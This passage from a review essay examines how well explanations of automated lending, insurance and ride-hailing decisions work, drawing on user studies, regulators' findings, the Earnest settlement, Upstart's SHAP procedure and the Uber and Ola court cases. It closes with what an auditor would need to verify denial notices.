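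*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a test of GAM Coach, a program that lets people work out their own plan by asking what-if questions. Participants liked the control, but counterintuitive plans sometimes confused them. A study would have to follow applicants until they reapplied to find out whether advice people like better gets more of them approved.

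Evidence on contesting decisions is weaker still. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR. The experts were evenly split on whether SHAP values for one decision would let a person contest it effectively, and most considered the values inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair under other laws. These are informed opinions about what applicants could do, and the study did not observe any applicant contesting a decision.

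Researchers could measure error correction more directly by putting a mistake in each participant's file, such as someone else's missed payment, and counting how many people find it with each type of notice. None of these experiments did so, although correcting errors is one of the official reasons the US requires notices.

### Participants with little at stake

Most participants judged decisions about fictional strangers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that participants like these don't face the consequences of a refusal and can't appeal or ask for a human review. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage might read the explanation much more carefully, or be too upset to take it in. She also knows her own finances, which would help her find a mistake in the file.

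Paid participants probably read explanations more carefully than many people who open a letter at home. In the 2026 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants worked on desktop computers, had good ratings from earlier studies and were excluded if they failed attention checks. When Binns and colleagues tried out their materials, people mostly ignored the explanations until the researchers put the explanations in dialog boxes. Comprehension rates in such experiments may therefore be higher than they would be for explanations sent by ordinary mail.

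Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't test whether they understand its implications. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read that a bank had rejected Cora, who is 57, and chose the more useful of two pieces of feedback. The first was that the bank would have rejected her even if she had asked for a much smaller loan. The second added "because your Age is 57". Many readers might prefer the second, but their choice wouldn't show whether they realized that a refusal based on age could be illegal.

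Asking people whether they understand an explanation does not reliably show whether they do, because someone who has completely misread it can sincerely say yes. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants rated the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made", which Binns and colleagues also used.

Results from people who make decisions with an AI's help don't carry over easily to applicants. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) reports that feature-based explanations changed how fair these decision-makers considered the system and how often they followed it, but didn't help them recognize which recommendations were correct. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessing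 loan applications disagreed about every type of explanation. For example, eight found lists of weighted features helpful, while ten wanted to know why the features had those weights.

People in this role see many cases, so they can learn when to ignore an explanation, and they can overrule the system. An applicant usually sees one decision and can't change it herself. Even the 68 people who answered questions about SHAP stories were playing bank employees, so their results may not apply to the customers who would receive those stories.

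## What notices and explanations look like in use

Few outsiders can observe how organizations explain real decisions. Most of the evidence comes from financial supervisors, state investigators, company websites and people who demanded an explanation. Supervisors and courts mostly see cases where something went wrong, and companies choose what to publish.

### Examiners at auto lenders

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of auto lenders that used AI models, some with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their denial notices complied with the law, including in how they chose the reasons when a denial was based on the model's score. The lenders also hadn't checked that this process produced accurate reasons, and the CFPB told them to test and validate it.

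The examiners therefore found that checks were missing, not that the reasons were false. The CFPB doesn't report how many notices the examiners reviewed or whether any applicant received a wrong reason. A lender that had never tested its reasons might still have sent accurate ones, but it couldn't have known whether they were accurate.

In the same report, examiners looking for discrimination at credit card lenders went further and built alternative versions of the lenders' models with the same type of algorithm. For most of these models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well. Comparing a sample of notices with a model should take less work, so examiners with similar access to the auto lenders' models could have estimated how often the stated reasons were wrong.

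The findings don't establish how common the problem is. The report covers selected examinations, doesn't name the lenders, and generally uses the plural even when a finding concerns only one institution. By January 2025 the lenders had changed their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which examiners were still reviewing. Four months later, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular it had cited as the basis for the duty to validate.

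The CFPB recognized this gap before issuing that circular. In an archived blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, it listed three topics it wanted to explore with lenders. One was the accuracy of explanation methods. Another was how to choose the principal reasons, because the official examples date from 1982 and lenders might not know how to apply them to AI models. The post now carries a warning that its description of the rules is incomplete.

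### Earnest's drop-down menu

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations, shows in more detail how a wrong reason can get into a notice. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (July 10, 2025). The payment also covers other alleged violations, such as automatically refusing applicants without a green card. Earnest denies all the allegations, and the case was settled without a trial.

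According to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest employees who refused an application by hand had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about an applicant's education, such as the type of degree, the school's rank and its students' average loan default rate. At various times, the menu left out some of these. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

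Earnest also had a model that generated reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, without any insight into that model.

Neither a better attribution method nor a simpler model would have fixed the drop-down menu. A correct result is useless if the employee can't select it, and Earnest's model for refinancing student loans started as a simple scorecard, with variables and weights that people had chosen. Regulation B's commentary forbids lenders from ticking the closest reason on a form when the true one is missing, a mistake that a drop-down menu makes very easy.

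The missing reasons may also have hidden discrimination. The Attorney General's Office alleges that the school default rate, which Earnest used in its refinancing model until September 2017, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant who read that her school's default rate had counted against her might have objected, but she would not have known to if the menu lacked that reason and she received a substitute.

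Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure it uses interpretable models, a term the document doesn't define. It must also make it possible to validate each reason on every notice. This is stricter than the CFPB's instruction to auto lenders to validate their overall method, because a method that is usually right can still be wrong about one person.

The settlement gives no count of inaccurate notices, and one company's menu can't show how many other lenders have the same problem.

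### What Upstart publishes

Upstart, which provides AI lending models to other lenders, describes its own procedure in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*:

1. Compute a SHAP value for each feature of a refused application.
2. Combine the values of similar features into groups, and rank the groups by how much they counted against the applicant.
3. Choose a sentence that fits the applicant's figures, such as one stating that her balances were too high.
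4. Change the sentence if the relevant data were missing.

The last two steps make notices more useful than US law requires, since a lender doesn't have to tell an applicant whether a figure was too high or too low. An applicant who reads only "current savings and investments" might think she has to save more. If Upstart didn't have the figure, it cites a "lack of information" instead, and she may only need to supply a bank statement.

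However, the third step compares the sentence with the applicant's file rather than with the model's behavior. Suppose her balances are high and contributed to the refusal. "Balances too high" would fit her file even if somewhat lower balances would not have improved her score. Upstart could test this by lowering the balances in her file and running the model again.

The second step could also rank groups incorrectly if Upstart adds up the SHAP values in each group, the shortcut that Sudjianto and Burakov warned against.

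By the end of 2024, Upstart planned to have a language model draft a message for each group of features, which a person would revise before Upstart used it. This is safer than having a language model write each applicant's letter, since a person can check a limited set of messages in advance.

Upstart calls its notices accurate but publishes no error rate. It also doesn't say whom it compares applicants with or which version of SHAP it uses, so an outsider couldn't reproduce the reasons in the notices even with a copy of the model.

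Partner lenders can use a dashboard to look up the top reasons for approving or refusing any application, according to Upstart's *Fair lending*. The dashboard shows a bank which reasons the procedure produced, but the bank would need to run the model itself to find out whether they were right. Upstart's *What Is an Adverse Action Letter And What to Do Next* suggests that an applicant whose letter mentions high credit use might pay down her cards before she reapplies. This is sensible advice, but she can't be sure from a SHAP value that following it will raise her score.

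Upstart is one of the few lenders whose use of SHAP in notices is on public record. The CFPB and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office don't name the explanation methods of the lenders they investigated. Shanklin and colleagues note that Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the Shapley procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed. The application doesn't show that the bank uses the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues add that the developers of other tools for denial notices, including Upstart's, have published less detail.

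### Asking insurers how they set a price

Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) tested the right to an explanation in *Explaining automated decision-making* by recruiting customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer cited Article 15 of the GDPR and asked their insurer to explain, with formulas or a description, how it had set the price of their home insurance.

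The researchers chose countries where members of their team worked and recruited one volunteer per company. The study therefore shows what each insurer told one person, and another employee might have answered differently. The insurers covered 90 to 95 percent of the Swedish market but less than half of the Dutch and Polish markets.

The answers had shortcomings and omissions. Dexe and colleagues suggest that differences between the GDPR's language versions could lead companies to interpret the duty differently. In their earlier study of seven Swedish insurers, no company gave a complete answer. Three gave no information about the basic workings of the insurance, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of such studies. Dexe and colleagues also describe a 2020 study in which other researchers sent requests to 15 consumer companies, none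 of which explained its algorithms.

An incomplete answer isn't necessarily illegal. People have a right to learn about the logic only if the company makes the kind of automated decision that the GDPR covers, and setting the price of home insurance may not qualify. Dexe and colleagues found it hard to tell whether any of the seven Swedish insurers had broken the law, apart from one that took too long. The review reports three unjustified delays.

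The insurers' difficulty probably had little to do with complex models. A 2021 study by some of the same researchers suggested that insurers were convinced AI would be valuable but weren't using it much. An insurer that sets prices with an ordinary table of risk factors doesn't need SHAP to explain those prices. Insurers may use more AI now, so newer requests could also run into technical problems.

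*The explanation dialogues* summarizes guidance from regulators, which recommends that a company tell people how it builds any profile it uses, including the statistics involved, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. An insurer could do this without disclosing its whole pricing formula.

People may have to send repeated reminders to get a personal reply. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* describes one set of access requests in which 56 percent of cases needed a reminder before someone sent a non-automated answer, and 13 percent needed more than four.

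### Drivers who went to court

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued in Amsterdam for information the companies had refused to give them. The nonprofit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeals on behalf of members of a British drivers' union and a driver based in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. One case against Uber involved four drivers and another involved six.

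The court summaries describe some of what drivers received. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber told drivers it was deactivating their accounts because they had broken its terms by committing fraud. A driver can't answer that accusation without knowing which trips looked suspicious and why. WageIndicator also reports that Ola sent drivers some digital files and copies of documents but wrongly rejected their requests for more.

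In 2021, a lower court ordered Ola to explain the automatic penalties it charged for rides it considered invalid. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Ola had to disclose the "main assessment criteria" and their role in the decisions, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the remaining requests on April 4, 2023. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors in their decisions and the weight of each "at an aggregated level". The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The court rejected the trade-secret defense because the companies could give partial information without revealing their secrets.

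Aggregate weights are a global explanation, so a driver whose fraud score was high for an unusual reason would also need his own figures.

The court applied the right only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the Austrian data protection authority's approach. In 2020, the authority granted such a request even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

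Winning the case didn't guarantee an explanation. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision in the case of two dismissed drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers had a union and a nonprofit to support them through several rounds of litigation, but few people who receive an unsatisfactory answer have that help.

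A foundation, WIE International, has since brought a collective action for Uber drivers in seven countries. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, describes how it collected data on completed trips through access requests. The consultancy Oxera used these data to estimate how Uber's automated system had affected earnings. It found that 48 percent of drivers in the Dutch dataset were earning less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year.

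Those estimates are preliminary and come from a party seeking damages, but they show what people can learn by pooling their data. A driver who has only his own trips can't tell whether the algorithm or a quiet month changed his pay. Records from many drivers can reveal a pattern in pay, though not which features of a driver's data produced a particular fare. WIE International still alleges that drivers don't know which data Uber uses about them or how those data affect their pay.

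### Fines for inadequate explanations

In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority announced on September 30, 2025 that it had fined a financial company €492,000. The company's automated system had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company didn't give them enough information. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process.

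The authority didn't name the company or publish its answers to the customers, so readers can't tell whether those answers were vague, incomplete or false. The customers had good credit, so they had an obvious reason to be suspicious. Someone with a poor credit record might assume that a refusal was justified and never ask, even if the system had used the wrong data.

Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 over an automated credit card refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. Austria's authority ordered a credit-scoring company and an energy supplier to explain their automated decisions in terms an average person could understand, rather than provide technical documentation, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The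 Austrian standard concerns whether people can understand an explanation, and a regulator would have to examine the system to check whether the explanation is also true.

### What it would take to check a notice

An applicant can check whether the facts in her notice are correct, but not whether they were the main reasons for the refusal. For that, she would need to see how the score changes when her file changes. She can't test this by sending altered applications to a real lender, because she would have to lie about her finances.

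An auditor could do it with the lender's help. The auditor would need the records from the day of the decision, as well as several things that outsiders rarely get.

| What the auditor needs | Why |
|---|---|
| A random sample of refusals, with their notices | Complaints and lawsuits reveal only the cases that somebody noticed |
| A way to run the original model on altered files | Stored scores can't show what would have happened if a named factor had been different |
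| The stage at which the lender refused each applicant | A rule or an employee may have refused her, in which case the score isn't the reason |
| Every reason the lender could print, and the features behind each one | The right reason may have been missing from the list |
| A reference and a definition of "principal" | Otherwise two auditors can disagree about the same notice |

Earnest's process shows why the third item matters. It had three automated stages, two of which also included rules that refused applicants outright. Until 2018, employees could override the models' recommendations. An auditor who compared all of Earnest's notices with the final risk score would have marked some correct notices as wrong.

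In practice, the lender and the auditor have to agree on the last item first, because the credit rules leave these choices open. Otherwise, the lender can dismiss any unfavorable result as a difference in method.

The lender could let the auditor submit altered files and receive only the scores, without handing over its model. The auditor would first submit the original files to confirm that this model had made the decisions. If she then checked 300 randomly chosen notices and found none wrong, she could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the lender's notices were wrong.

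The Earnest settlement provides some of this access. For four years, the company must keep a record of each automated lending decision, including the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their parameters and the dates it used them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office can request raw data and documents about the state's consumers, but Earnest does the validation itself and reports on its own compliance.

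Upstart let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The firm published reports on whether the model disadvantaged protected groups and whether a fairer one could predict equally well. The monitoring didn't cover other fair lending issues, but a similar arrangement could let an outsider compare denial notices with the model that produced them.
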